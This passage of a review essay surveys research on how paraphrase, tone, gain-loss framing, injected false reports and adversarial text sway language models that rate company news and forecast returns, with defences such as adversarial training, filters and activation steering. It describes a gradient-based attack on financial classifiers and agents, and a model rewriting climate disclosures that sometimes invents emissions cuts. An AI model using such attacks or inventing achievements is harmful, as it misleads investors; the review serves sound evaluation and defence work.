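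*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, a paper by Liu, Li and colleagues at the 2026 AAAI conference, reports far higher success rates. Their attack also adds text, in two stages. The first stage searches for a string of tokens that pushes the target model towards a wrong answer when added after the original text. To make the search tractable, the program treats each token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, uses gradients to improve the weights, and gradually forces each mixture back to a single token. The resulting string is usually gibberish, so in the second stage a small language model turns it into fluent text that is meant to have the same effect.

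The main tests concern sentiment labels, although the title refers to stock prediction. On the PhraseBank, the attack succeeded 92% to 93% of the time against FinBERT, 89% to 91% against FinGPT and about 85% against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Liu and colleagues also attacked three financial agents, each built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 36 to 53 percentage points across all nine combinations of agent and model. For example, FinRobot's accuracy fell from 89% to 36% when it ran on Qwen3-8B.

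These rates don't measure the effect of rewording, because an added sentence is new content that might reasonably change a careful reader's mind. The evidence that the meaning survived is an average embedding similarity of 0.85 and a naturalness score of 4.5 out of 5 from a language model. Roth and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.8, and people still rejected 41% of the rewrites they checked.

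The attack also depends on access to the target model's internals. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a random one, success against FinBERT fell from 92.5% to 12.3%. They list the assumption of white-box access as a limitation and leave transfer to other models for future research. An investor with a private model therefore can't infer much about its vulnerability from the 92.5% success rate.

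The same attack on the same data set can succeed at very different rates, depending on the target classifier and the constraints placed on the attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, succeeded about 7% of the time against FinBERT on the PhraseBank. Roth and colleagues ran it on PhraseBank sentences against a different classifier, under their own constraints, and it succeeded 50.9% of the time.

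### Retraining on rewritten text

One defence is adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. According to the review, Leippold and Turetken propose this, along with combining several different models and converting every sentence to a standard form before scoring it. The last is doubtful, according to the review, because financial language has no standard form.

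Liu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained FinBERT. TextFooler's success rate fell from 7% to 2%, and the rate for an attack that appends an unpolished string of tokens fell from 75.4% to 40%. Their own attack still succeeded 75% of the time, down from 92.5%. They suggest that retraining may not work against an attack if the training data included no examples of it.

Filters did even less to stop the attack. One rejected text to which a language model assigned a low probability. This is a good way to spot gibberish, but the fluent attack still succeeded 88% of the time. A separate attack detector reduced the success rate to 85%.

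Retraining could still help against rewording despite this result. All three attacks in that test differ from GPT-4o's paraphrases, and a classifier trained on several paraphrases of each sentence might well learn that falling losses are good news. A test of such training would have to include fresh paraphrases aimed at the retrained model, since a company can test its draft on the new version as easily as on the old one.

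Retraining also needs correct labels. If a paraphrase has really changed the sentiment, as many of Roth and colleagues' did, keeping the old label trains the classifier on a wrong answer.

### The missing test on newer models

The models tested so far are small by current standards. A limited search found no experiment that tests a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 on company sentences reworded without changing the facts.

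These models might do better, because they can easily compare €566 million with €515 million and work out that a smaller loss is an improvement. The three weaknesses of FinBERT and FinGPT look like errors that a more capable model would avoid. But this is a guess based on general ability, and similar reasoning in 2023 would have made BERT seem safe.

The nearest evidence concerns a different attack. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested trading agents on injected text, including a false report of a chief executive's arrest. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against GPT-4o, so GPT-5's ability to reason before answering didn't help much. But a model that believes a false report might still handle a paraphrase correctly. The same caution applies to *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026), which studies headlines with content that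 people can't see. Experiments that change the tone around fixed figures have included general-purpose models, but they test something different, because tone can be informative.

### Errors without an attacker

Ordinary text already contains phrasing that is hard for models to classify. Bisharat and Hean sorted the unanimous PhraseBank sentences by whether they contained negation, uncertainty or financial jargon, and compared the error rates of twelve models. Dictionaries made the most errors in every category. General-purpose models made far fewer, but usually more than the classifiers built for finance, several of which had been trained on the PhraseBank.

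The categories are crude. A sentence counts as negated if it contains any of 27 listed words, whether or not the word affects the sentiment. "The company will not change its dividend" would be in the same group as "The company did not make a profit".

The scores by label are more useful for judging strategic wording. All five general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had their lowest F1 score on positive sentences. Claude scored 90.9 on these, against 94.3 on negative sentences and 94.6 on neutral ones. The gap was wider for Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 82.7 on positive sentences and 92.4 on negative ones. Positive sentences were about twice as common as negative ones in the sample, so rarity doesn't explain the lower scores. The human annotators also had trouble with positive sentences, which again suggests that wording has the most influence when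 results are middling.

*SenseAI* (Kabalisa, 2026) reports a related pattern in newer models. Its data set contains 1,439 labels for news about 40 US stocks, mostly from GPT-5.2, with some from GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. The models chose among five labels from "bearish" to "bullish". They answered "slightly bullish" 61.3% of the time and "bullish" only 2.2%. Kabalisa attributes this to qualifiers. For example, "strong revenues despite market conditions" gets "slightly bullish", supposedly because "despite market conditions" offsets "strong revenues".

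A human reviewer corrected 51.4% of the labels, nearly always by one step, and never changed one from bullish to bearish or vice versa. The models' stated confidence was of little use in predicting which labels the reviewer would correct, as those with 70% confidence needed correction about as often as those with 60%.

This is weak evidence that qualifiers cause the effect. The only reviewer, a postgraduate finance student, saw the model's answer before judging it, which probably made reversals less likely. Kabalisa also offers the data set for sale and presents the models' errors as a reason to buy it. Most company news may be mildly good, in which case "slightly bullish" would often be right.

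The labels for bad news don't fit the explanation well either. If qualifiers pulled everything towards the middle, "slightly bearish" should be much more common than "bearish", but the models answered "bearish" 69 times and "slightly bearish" 32 times. These counts are too small to conclude much from, but they don't support the idea that a company can soften a bad result by adding "despite market conditions". Testing that would require giving the model the same paragraph several times with the qualifier and several times without it, which Kabalisa did not do.

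## Experiments that keep the figures fixed and change tone or framing

An experimenter can measure how much tone affects a model's forecast by showing it the same company results several times and changing only the commentary. Khaybullina (2026) did this with synthetic earnings announcements in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*. She independently varied whether the share price rose or fell over the previous 20 days (its momentum), whether the commentary was upbeat or gloomy, and whether earnings beat or missed the consensus (analysts' average forecast).

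### Tone against an earnings surprise

Khaybullina turns a miss into a beat by changing the consensus and keeping the company's results the same. The table shows one announcement in three versions. The figures are an invented example that follows the experiment's rules, and the commentary is one of the six pairs Khaybullina wrote.

| | Starting version | Tone changed | Surprise changed |
|---|---|---|---|
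| Earnings per share | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Earnings per share a year earlier | $1.76 | $1.76 | $1.76 |
| Consensus | $2.30 | $2.30 | $1.70 |
| Share price over 20 days | −6.0% | −6.0% | −6.0% |
| Commentary | "I feel pessimistic about this announcement." | "I feel optimistic about this announcement." | "I feel pessimistic about this announcement." |

Revenue matches the consensus in every version, and the company's guidance (its own forecast) does not change. The prompt labels the commentary as opinion that adds no facts. The model then answers A or B to predict whether the share price will react positively or negatively on the next trading day.

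Khaybullina works from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, not from a single reply. The score is

$$q = \frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{positive}) + P(\text{negative})}$$

Small models often favour one letter whatever it stands for, so each case runs twice with the meanings of A and B swapped, and the final score is the average of the two. The effect of tone is the average score with upbeat commentary minus the average score with gloomy commentary:

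$$\Delta_{\text{tone}} = \bar{q}_{\text{upbeat}} - \bar{q}_{\text{gloomy}}$$

If the score were 30% for the starting version and 70% after the change of tone, this pair would contribute 40 percentage points. The average covers 192 such pairs, which include profits and losses, rising and falling earnings, and earnings surprises of 2% and 15%. Khaybullina calculates the effects of momentum and of the earnings surprise in the same way.

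Six small open models each received 2,016 prompts, including the control tests. The last column comes from a separate test that gave the models only the earnings figures and required them to answer "beat" or "miss".

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect of momentum (points) | Effect of tone (points) | Effect of surprise (points) | Beat or miss identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 1.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55% |
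| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 16.6 | 30.4 | −0.2 | 64% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.82 | 20.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.61 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 96% |

Tone had a larger effect than the earnings surprise in five of the six models, but the tone effect was very large only in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini. The five include TinyLlama, which barely responded to either. TinyLlama's forecast changed in 83% of cases when A and B swapped meanings, so it was mostly choosing a letter regardless of its meaning.

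A response to tone is nearly always an error here, because the prompt rules out new facts. The question is about the share price, though, so a gloomy commentator might hint at how other investors will react. Past returns might also help to predict the next day's price. But neither possibility can justify Phi's 45-point response to a commentator's tone when its response to a real earnings surprise is only 7 points.

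### Preferring tone or misreading the figures

The four smallest models correctly identified a beat or a miss 51% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They could distinguish an optimistic sentence from a pessimistic one but mostly couldn't identify the direction of the surprise, so they can't have followed the tone after weighing it against the surprise.

Phi-3.5-mini identified 84% of the surprises correctly when it answered in words, and 77% when it chose from lettered answers like those in the forecasting task. A model that identified the surprise correctly 77% of the time and based its forecast on nothing else would have a surprise effect of about 54 points (77 minus 23). Phi's was 6.6 points. Misreading therefore explains only part of why Phi's effect was so small, unless the figures were much harder to find in the full announcement than on their own.

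Tone did not weaken the effect of the surprise either. When Khaybullina removed the commentary, the effect of the surprise on Phi's forecast was 5.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the same announcements with commentary. So Phi could usually recognise a beat but hardly treated it as a reason for the price to rise, and tone was the strongest of the remaining signals.

Phi did worse with loss-making companies. The surprise moved its forecast by 10.7 points when the company had made a profit but by only 2.5 when it had made a loss, although Phi identified beats about equally well in both groups. FinBERT had a similar weakness with falling losses. This is weak evidence at most, because each group has only 12 sets of figures and the commentary differed between the groups.

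Of the six models, only Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a competent reader. Tone still moved its score by 9.8 points, and removing the commentary raised the effect of the surprise from 86.9 to 96.9 points on the same announcements. Some of the response to tone may be a general sensitivity to irrelevant text. Changing an irrelevant detail about an office moved its score by an average of 5.7 points, in no consistent direction, while changing the tone moved it by 10.9.

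The 9.8 points may also understate how much tone could sway Qwen2.5-7B in a closer case, because most of its scores were near 0% or 100%, which left little room for tone to change them. Khaybullina also reports the effects in log-odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit. On that scale, the effect of tone was 3.5, nearly a quarter of the 15.6 for the earnings surprise. A change of 3.5 log-odds centred on 50% would take the score from about 15% to 85%. This is an extrapolation, because no company in the experiment reported earnings exactly in line with the consensus, but it fits the earlier evidence that wording has the most influence when results are middling.

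These results come from particular compressed copies of small models that are about two years old. When Khaybullina compared a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the full-precision original, the scores differed by 6 points on average and by up to 52. The gap between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen models suggests that a frontier model would follow the surprise, but it is much less certain that the remaining 10 points would disappear.

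### When the text states a conclusion

A model might defer more to an expert's conclusion than to the unattributed mood of Khaybullina's announcements. Hu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Fin-Bias* with 8,868 analyst reports about individual companies, averaging about 4,000 tokens each. The first sentence of each report gives the analyst's rating as bullish, neutral or bearish. Nineteen models had to analyse each report and give their own rating with the original first sentence, with that sentence removed, and with a false rating in its place.

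| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Agrees with analyst, rating removed | Agrees with the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.3% | 84.4% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

(The list of models in the paper has GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, which the results shorten to GPT-5 and GPT-4.)

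High agreement with the rating removed does not by itself show deference, because the rest of the report supports the analyst's view and 72% of the ratings are bullish. A program that always answered "bullish" would agree 72% of the time. The effect of showing the rating is the difference between the columns. GPT-5's disagreements with the analyst fell by more than half when the rating was shown, from 12.6% of reports to 5.4%.

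The false ratings are a stronger test, but Hu and Zhao don't report how often the model would have chosen the same rating anyway. The other columns give an upper limit. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports when it saw no rating, so at most 12.6% of its ratings could have matched the false one by coincidence. When it saw the false rating, 33.5% matched. One false sentence in a report of several pages therefore changed at least a fifth of GPT-5's ratings.

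By the same calculation, Gemma-7B may not have followed the false rating, since only 11.5% of its answers matched it and up to 12.4% could have matched by coincidence. Yet a genuine rating raised its agreement with the analyst by ten points. Perhaps it used the rating to settle doubtful cases and ignored it when it contradicted the rest of the report. Hu and Zhao put the average agreement with false ratings at about 30%, but the figures for the 19 models average 38%. These figures show no clear relation to model size.

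The analysts in this sample did not predict returns well, which weakens the case for following them. Hu and Zhao sorted the later returns into bullish, neutral and bearish, and the analysts' ratings were right 33.1% of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5 scored 33.0% with the rating and 33.6% without it, so deferring to the analyst had little effect on its accuracy.

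A company's press release often has the same structure as these reports, with a conclusion such as "another strong quarter" above the figures. The comparison is loose, because analysts, unlike companies, are supposed to be independent. But if a model gives that much weight to a rating that the rest of the text contradicts, spin may be more effective in the opening conclusion than in the adjectives further down.

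### Describing the same odds as a gain or a loss

Framing can change the impression a figure gives without adding any opinion. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about important decisions, 60 of them financial. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version presents the same odds as a 40% chance that there won't be one. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

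The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases, and the other changes (98.1% of the total) were into or out of "uncertain". Unlike many of the label changes in the paraphrasing experiments, these changes had a clear direction. Of the 2,153 changed answers, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no" under the loss wording and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". At least 92% of the changes therefore made the advice more cautious when the text named the bad outcome.

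Loss wording also raised the risk rating by an average of 0.29 points. The increase was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, and 0.11 when it was 80%. If this carries over to company text, a company with poor prospects has the most to gain from naming the favourable outcome. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and they also found that the answers to loss versions made the action sound riskier.

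Random variation can't explain these differences. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated runs of the same conversational prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time.

If two versions of a text carry the same information and a model answers them differently, at least one answer must be wrong. But the choice of framing can itself carry information. A friend who talks about a 40% chance of failure, rather than a 60% chance of success, may be signalling doubt, and an adviser might reasonably respond to that. A company's framing is weaker evidence, because a company has an obvious reason to choose the flattering version whatever its prospects.

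*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses an older kind of test, in which the model chooses between a safe option and a gamble. One of the four scenarios concerns money, with a $600,000 reserve fund at risk. The safe option preserves $200,000 for certain. The gamble has a chance of between 10% and 50% of preserving everything, and otherwise preserves nothing. The loss version describes the same outcomes in terms of money lost rather than money preserved.

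All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models could then read up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 11 with two cards and 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four.

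Most of the cards favour the safe option, so they might have closed the gap by giving every model a reason to choose it. Some cards also restate the outcomes in the opposite frame, and the prompt with cards had a different format. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge all three problems, which leave it unclear whether more facts reduce the influence of framing. It would be encouraging if they did, since investors usually give a model whole documents.

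The results also differed a lot between scenarios. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from a disease outbreak scenario, where the loss version described the outcomes in terms of deaths. In every other scenario, including the reserve fund, both models chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time under either wording. A test about lives may therefore exaggerate how much these two models respond to framing about money, at least when they have more to read.

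### Whether reasoning models are immune

None of those six models used extended reasoning before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the conversational models responded to the frame and the reasoning models did not. The results of Zhang and colleagues' seven-model study seem to contradict this. Two of their models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can reason at length, yet they changed their advice in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases, both slightly above the average for the seven.

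The answer options could explain much of the difference. GPT-5 switched between "yes" and "no" in only 1.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2%, so both might have looked nearly immune in a test that offered only those two answers. But a forced choice could also have turned some of their "uncertain" answers into reversals. Settling this would require testing the same models in both formats.

Another possible explanation is that the scenarios differ in how much a model can calculate. In Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario, saving 200 of 600 people for certain has the same expected result as a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Working this out shows that the wording makes no difference. The startup scenario gives a probability but no payoffs, so extra reasoning can't produce an answer, and the wording can have more influence.

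If reasoning models resist framing by doing the arithmetic, they should be harder to sway about a company's results than about its prospects. "The company limited the rise in its loss to $10 million, for a total of $40 million" lets the reader work out that the previous loss was $30 million. "We expect most of our trials to succeed" gives the reader little to calculate with. This is a guess based on studies of other kinds of decision, and none of the studies in this group compared results with prospects.

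Some frames also leave the reader to infer an outcome that another frame states. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a vote in which everyone who picks option A survives, while those who pick B die unless enough others also pick it. When the wording stated that A guarantees survival, 4.3% of answers were B. When it left this to be inferred and mentioned that everyone survives if most people choose B, 68.8% were. Some of this difference may come from models failing to infer the unstated outcome. The vote has nothing to do with finance, but companies also decide which half of a comparison to state.

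The measured rates also vary between sets of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 32.6% of cases on the main set, but in only 14.1% when Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8% to 32.0%, so it would be unwise to call a model immune or susceptible based on one set of prompts.

There is little financial evidence on gain and loss framing. A quarter of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios are financial, but they report no separate rate for these scenarios, which concern personal decisions. Chandramouli and Gernand have one financial scenario in four. Neither study uses text that a company wrote about itself.

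### Instructions, standard forms and filters

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the wording. When Zhang and colleagues instructed three models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on those, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. Khaybullina's prompts already included a statement that the commentary added no facts, but tone still had large effects. Wu and colleagues had more success with prompts about a speaker's incentives, possibly because these give a reason to distrust the speaker.

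Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of changed answers much more by changing the text instead. They replaced each probability with a standard sentence that gives both halves, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. This makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so the share was bound to fall. It went from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the remaining 6.7% is just random variation between runs. The drop doesn't mean that the models became any less sensitive to framing.

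The standard sentence is hard to produce in practice. Zhang and colleagues built their prompts from templates, so they knew every probability in advance. An investor's software would have to find each framed statement in a filing and convert it correctly. That looks feasible for results, which could go into a table with this year's figure, last year's figure and the consensus. It is harder for statements about the future that contain no numbers, and the frame might also sway a language model doing the conversion. A standard table also can't help a model like Phi-3.5-mini, which made little use of the surprise even without commentary.

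To remove opinions, Hu and Zhao deleted the analyst's rating and every sentence that contained a word from a published list of strongly subjective words. GPT-4's accuracy in predicting returns rose from 33.9% to 35.9%, GPT-5's from 33.6% to 34.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 34.2% to 36.5%. All of these are still below the 40% from always answering "neutral". Deleting praise may have made the models answer "neutral" more often, which would raise accuracy without any better analysis. Companies could also avoid the listed words, as they did with sentiment dictionaries.

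Hu and Zhao also retrained three open models to prefer answers that disregard the analyst's opinion over answers that follow it, and report that this reduced deference and improved accuracy. A model wrote the preferred answers after being given the rating that later returns justified, so the training may also have taught the models to argue from hindsight.

### Intervening inside the model

An investor who runs an open model can also alter its internal values while it reads. Hwang, Kim and colleagues developed a method, VALIGN, that does this without retraining (*Framing Matters*, 2026). They tested it on moral, medical and legal decisions and on conflicts between personal obligations, but not on financial decisions. Their frames emphasise different values, present consequences as immediate or distant, or describe an action more vividly.

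VALIGN begins with a prompt that tells the model to step back from the presentation and rely on its core values. The method then changes **h**, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one of the model's later layers. To prepare for this, the researchers ask the model what values guide its decisions and record the resulting internal direction as **w**. They also compare **h** for framed and unframed versions of many scenarios, and extract four directions, **v**₁ to **v**₄, along which time and vividness framing move it most. When the model reads a new text, the method replaces **h** with

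$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{w} - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{v}_i\right]\mathbf{v}_i$$

where α sets the strength of the push towards the model's stated values. The sum removes everything that lies along the four framing directions. If a frame moved **h** only along those directions, the rest of the model would receive the same numbers with or without it.

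The share of decisions that changed with framing fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral-7B. Paraphrases with no deliberate framing changed 11% to 23% of decisions in the untreated models, depending on the model and the part of the text. Vivid descriptions changed no more decisions than paraphrases did, so much of the apparent framing effect may be general sensitivity to rewording.

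In these tests, instructing the models to judge objectively raised the share of changed decisions to between 51% and 53%. A model choosing at random between two options would change its decision about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers altogether rather than making them more sensitive to framing.

Using VALIGN in finance would require care because it matters to investors whether a loss will last one quarter or five years. Removing a model's sensitivity to time could remove useful information along with the framing. A version for company text might take its directions from pairs like Khaybullina's, where only the mood changes. Hwang and colleagues measured whether decisions stayed the same, but a model can be consistent by ignoring relevant information.

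Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, looked for more specific internal features in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal numbers into a much longer list of mostly zeros. Each entry, or feature, tends to become active for one recognisable concept. They matched 7,278 of the 131,072 features to economic topics, and can raise or lower a feature's value to see how the model's answer changes.

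Raising a feature associated with positive sentiment steadily increased the share of company news that the model labelled positive, and lowering it reduced that share. With the feature lowered, larger returns followed the stories that the model did label positive, and the Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy based on the labels (its return relative to its volatility) rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Prompting the model to be "less optimistic" instead caused abrupt changes and gave ratios well below 4.24.

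This is evidence that a sentiment feature can make a model read company news more favourably. It doesn't establish that a company can activate the feature by changing its tone, because good facts might activate it just as well. Researchers could test this by giving the same model announcements with identical figures but different tones. If upbeat commentary raised the feature's activation, and suppressing the feature removed the effect on the forecast, that would be good evidence that tone affects the forecast through the feature. Asking the model to explain its forecast would be less reliable, since Chen and colleagues found that its explanations often didn't match the features that had contributed to its answers.

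## Experiments that rewrite or rearrange whole disclosures

Khaybullina's announcements had one sentence of commentary each, but the MD&A section of a real quarterly report usually runs to several thousand words. A company can rewrite all of it, move a loss to a less prominent place, or surround the loss with other material. The most direct way to test whether this works would be to rewrite complete filings or earnings calls while keeping every fact, then measure how much a language model's forecast changes. Researchers seem to run this kind of test least often, and a limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no example.

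Judging by its subtitle, Lehner's *The Future of Accounting: Sentiment Analysis in AI-Rewritten SEC Filings* (2024, cited in *Utilizing Pre-trained and Large Language Models for 10-K Items Segmentation*, 2025) is close to this test but probably measures sentiment scores rather than forecasts. More recent work tends to keep the filing fixed and vary something else. For instance, *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) gives a model identical passages from an annual report and varies the role the model plays, such as an activist short-seller.

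*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for unaltered filings. It used 13 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to score companies from the MD&A sections of 45,964 quarterly reports. Scores from Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest models, had an average rank correlation of 0.07 with the companies' market-adjusted returns on the day investors could first trade on the report. Because this link is so weak, a test of rewriting would do better to measure changes in the model's score than changes in trading profits, which would mostly be noise.

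### How much information the tone of a call carries

*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) used 35,203 annual earnings calls by 5,370 US companies to estimate how much the tone of executives' remarks reveals about later earnings.

Matera first built a predictor from real calls. Matera blanked out every number in the executives' prepared remarks and used FinBERT to turn the remaining words into an embedding of 768 numbers. A machine-learning model then combined the embedding with 446 financial measures, including the latest earnings surprise and the share-price reaction. Matera trained one version to predict the earnings change that human analysts forecast in the 15 days after the call, and another to predict the change the company later reported.

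Next, Llama 3 70B rewrote the remarks in six ways, with instructions to keep the figures. One prompt asked for a more optimistic tone, another for a more confident chief executive, and a third for more emphasis on risks and uncertainties. A second instance of the same model checked that each rewrite had kept the numbers and structure and had clearly changed the tone. Matera then put the rewritten text through the predictor:

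$$\text{effect} = F(s, e') - F(s, e)$$

Here *F* is the trained predictor, *s* the company's financial measures, *e* the embedding of the original remarks and *e′* the embedding of the rewrite. The effects below are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price.

| Rewrite | Effect on analysts' forecasts | Effect on predicted later earnings |
|---|---|---|
| More positive sentiment | +34.9 | +25.8 |
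| More confidence | +6.1 | +25.8 |
| More uncertainty | −9.2 | −41.1 |

For a company with a $100 share price, the more positive rewrite raises the predicted analyst forecast by about 35 cents per share, or about a tenth of the standard deviation of the forecast changes in the sample.

Rewriting an old call can't change what the company went on to earn, so the last column estimates how much better or worse companies did when their executives really talked that way, compared with companies with similar figures. These estimates justify a response of about 26 basis points to a positive tone, but the actual response is 35, so roughly a quarter of it is excessive. Analysts respond too little to confidence and uncertainty. A company that wanted higher forecasts would therefore do better to sound cheerful than confident, even though both are equally good signs of later earnings.

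This experiment uses a machine representation of the text to estimate how human analysts would respond, and does not test a language model as an analyst. It is still relevant here because it offers evidence that tone carries some real information, so a language model is not automatically wrong to react to tone.

The text adds a modest amount of information to the financial measures. On its own, it explained roughly 25% to 40% of the variation in analysts' expected earnings changes, but most of that overlapped with what the measures explained. Adding the text to the measures raised the explained variation in later earnings from 54.6% to 55.8% one year ahead, and from 33.3% to 35.4% three years ahead. Matera reports that these gains are statistically significant.

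Some of the rewrites also changed facts. In one published example, "This quarter's performance was in line with our expectations" became "excellent, surpassing expectations". In another, a product that the company thought "will perform well" became one "already exceeding expectations". Neither sentence contains a number, so a judge that looks for changed numbers could pass both. A careful reader should raise a forecast when a company beats expectations, so the 35 basis points probably include some response to false good news.

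The individual figures need some caution too. Sentiment and confidence have exactly the same effect on later earnings, 25.76 basis points, which may be a copying error. The discussion of the results also describes confidence's effects on forecasts and earnings as of "comparable magnitude", although they are about 6 and 26 basis points respectively. The excessive response to optimism and the weak response to uncertainty are safer findings, since the paper's conclusion repeats both.

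FinBERT's labels can change when a sentence is merely paraphrased, so its embeddings might also shift because Llama writes differently from a chief executive. Matera compares each rewrite with the original remarks, but comparing it with a neutral rewrite by Llama would separate the effect of tone from the effect of changing the author.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the past. Frankel and Kartik's theory implies that 26 basis points would become too much once companies began using a model to make their remarks more positive.

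### Rewriting answers for a machine judge

Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, had a language model read company disclosures, though about climate rather than earnings. They used answers that European companies gave in 2022 to CDP, an organisation that collects voluntary reports on emissions. In these answers, the companies described their emissions targets and their progress towards them. The researchers used CDP's "A-List" of leading companies as a rough guide to which answers should score well.

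GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored the answers in two ways:

- **Numerical rating.** The model rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities. If it gives a 70% chance to "3" and 30% to "4", the score is 3.3.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The model compares the answer with 24 others chosen at random and picks the better one each time. The score is the expected share of wins, from 0 to 100.

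The prompts included instructions for the model to ignore length and irrelevant information. The same model then rewrote the answers of 100 companies outside the A-List to make them seem greener, under three sets of rules. The original answers averaged 2.96 on the rating scale and 48.2 in the comparisons. The last two columns show how much of these companies' original gap with the A-List the rewriting closed, calculated from the published distances between the two sets of scores.

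| Rules for the rewriter | Gain in rating | Gain in comparisons | Gap closed, rating | Gap closed, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.63 | +13.6 | 88% | 67% |
| No invented achievements | +0.56 | +10.5 | 82% | 54% |
| No invented achievements, same length | +0.24 | +2.6 | 35% | 25% |

Forbidding the model to invent achievements made little difference to the gains. Also requiring it to keep the original length reduced them much more, so room to elaborate seems to have helped it more than permission to invent achievements. One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. With no rules, the model wrote that the company had already achieved a 10% cut. When it couldn't invent achievements, it wrote that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies", which wasn't in the original either but is hard to disprove.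 When it also had to keep the original length, it mostly corrected the English.

The rewriter sometimes broke the rules, so the comparison between them is imperfect. Chuang and colleagues found invented emissions cuts in several answers that should have had none. The fixed-length versions seemed to have the fewest, so their gain may have been smaller partly because they were more accurate, and not only because they were shorter. No experts labelled the rewrites, so the study can't show how much of each gain the judge should not have awarded.

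Weak answers gained the most. The largest increases, of about two points, went to answers that initially scored between 1 and 2, while few rewritten answers scored much above 4. This is partly because stronger answers had less room to improve on the five-point scale. Weak answers also had more bad writing to fix. The judge's instructions counted clarity in an answer's favour, so correcting a garbled sentence may have fairly earned a higher score.

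Pairwise comparison resisted rewriting best, probably because it had spread the companies out more to begin with. Rewriting narrowed the gap to the A-List by about the same share of the scale under both methods, so more of the gap remained under pairwise comparison. The ratings clustered around 3 and 4, where half a point is enough to make an ordinary company look like a leader.

A fund that ranks companies and buys the top ones is in a similar position, since a small change in score can move a company far up the ranking when many scores are close together. Comparison would have another advantage if every company used the same rewriting tool: a uniform improvement in style would raise every rating but cancel out in comparisons, where the average share of wins is always 50%.

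In other ways, climate scoring is a poor guide to financial analysis. The climate judge was grading the quality of an answer, and clear writing is part of that, but a model that forecasts earnings should give little weight to clarity for its own sake. The forecasting model would usually also have audited accounts and analysts' forecasts to check the text against, while the climate judge had only the answer. GPT-4o-mini may also have favoured text it had written itself, which a company could exploit only if it knew what model its investors used. The two tasks are still alike in that a company describes itself to readers it wants to impress and mixes plans with results. The resemblance is probably closest for the parts of a filing that discuss strategy and prospects.

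### Finding a fact without using it

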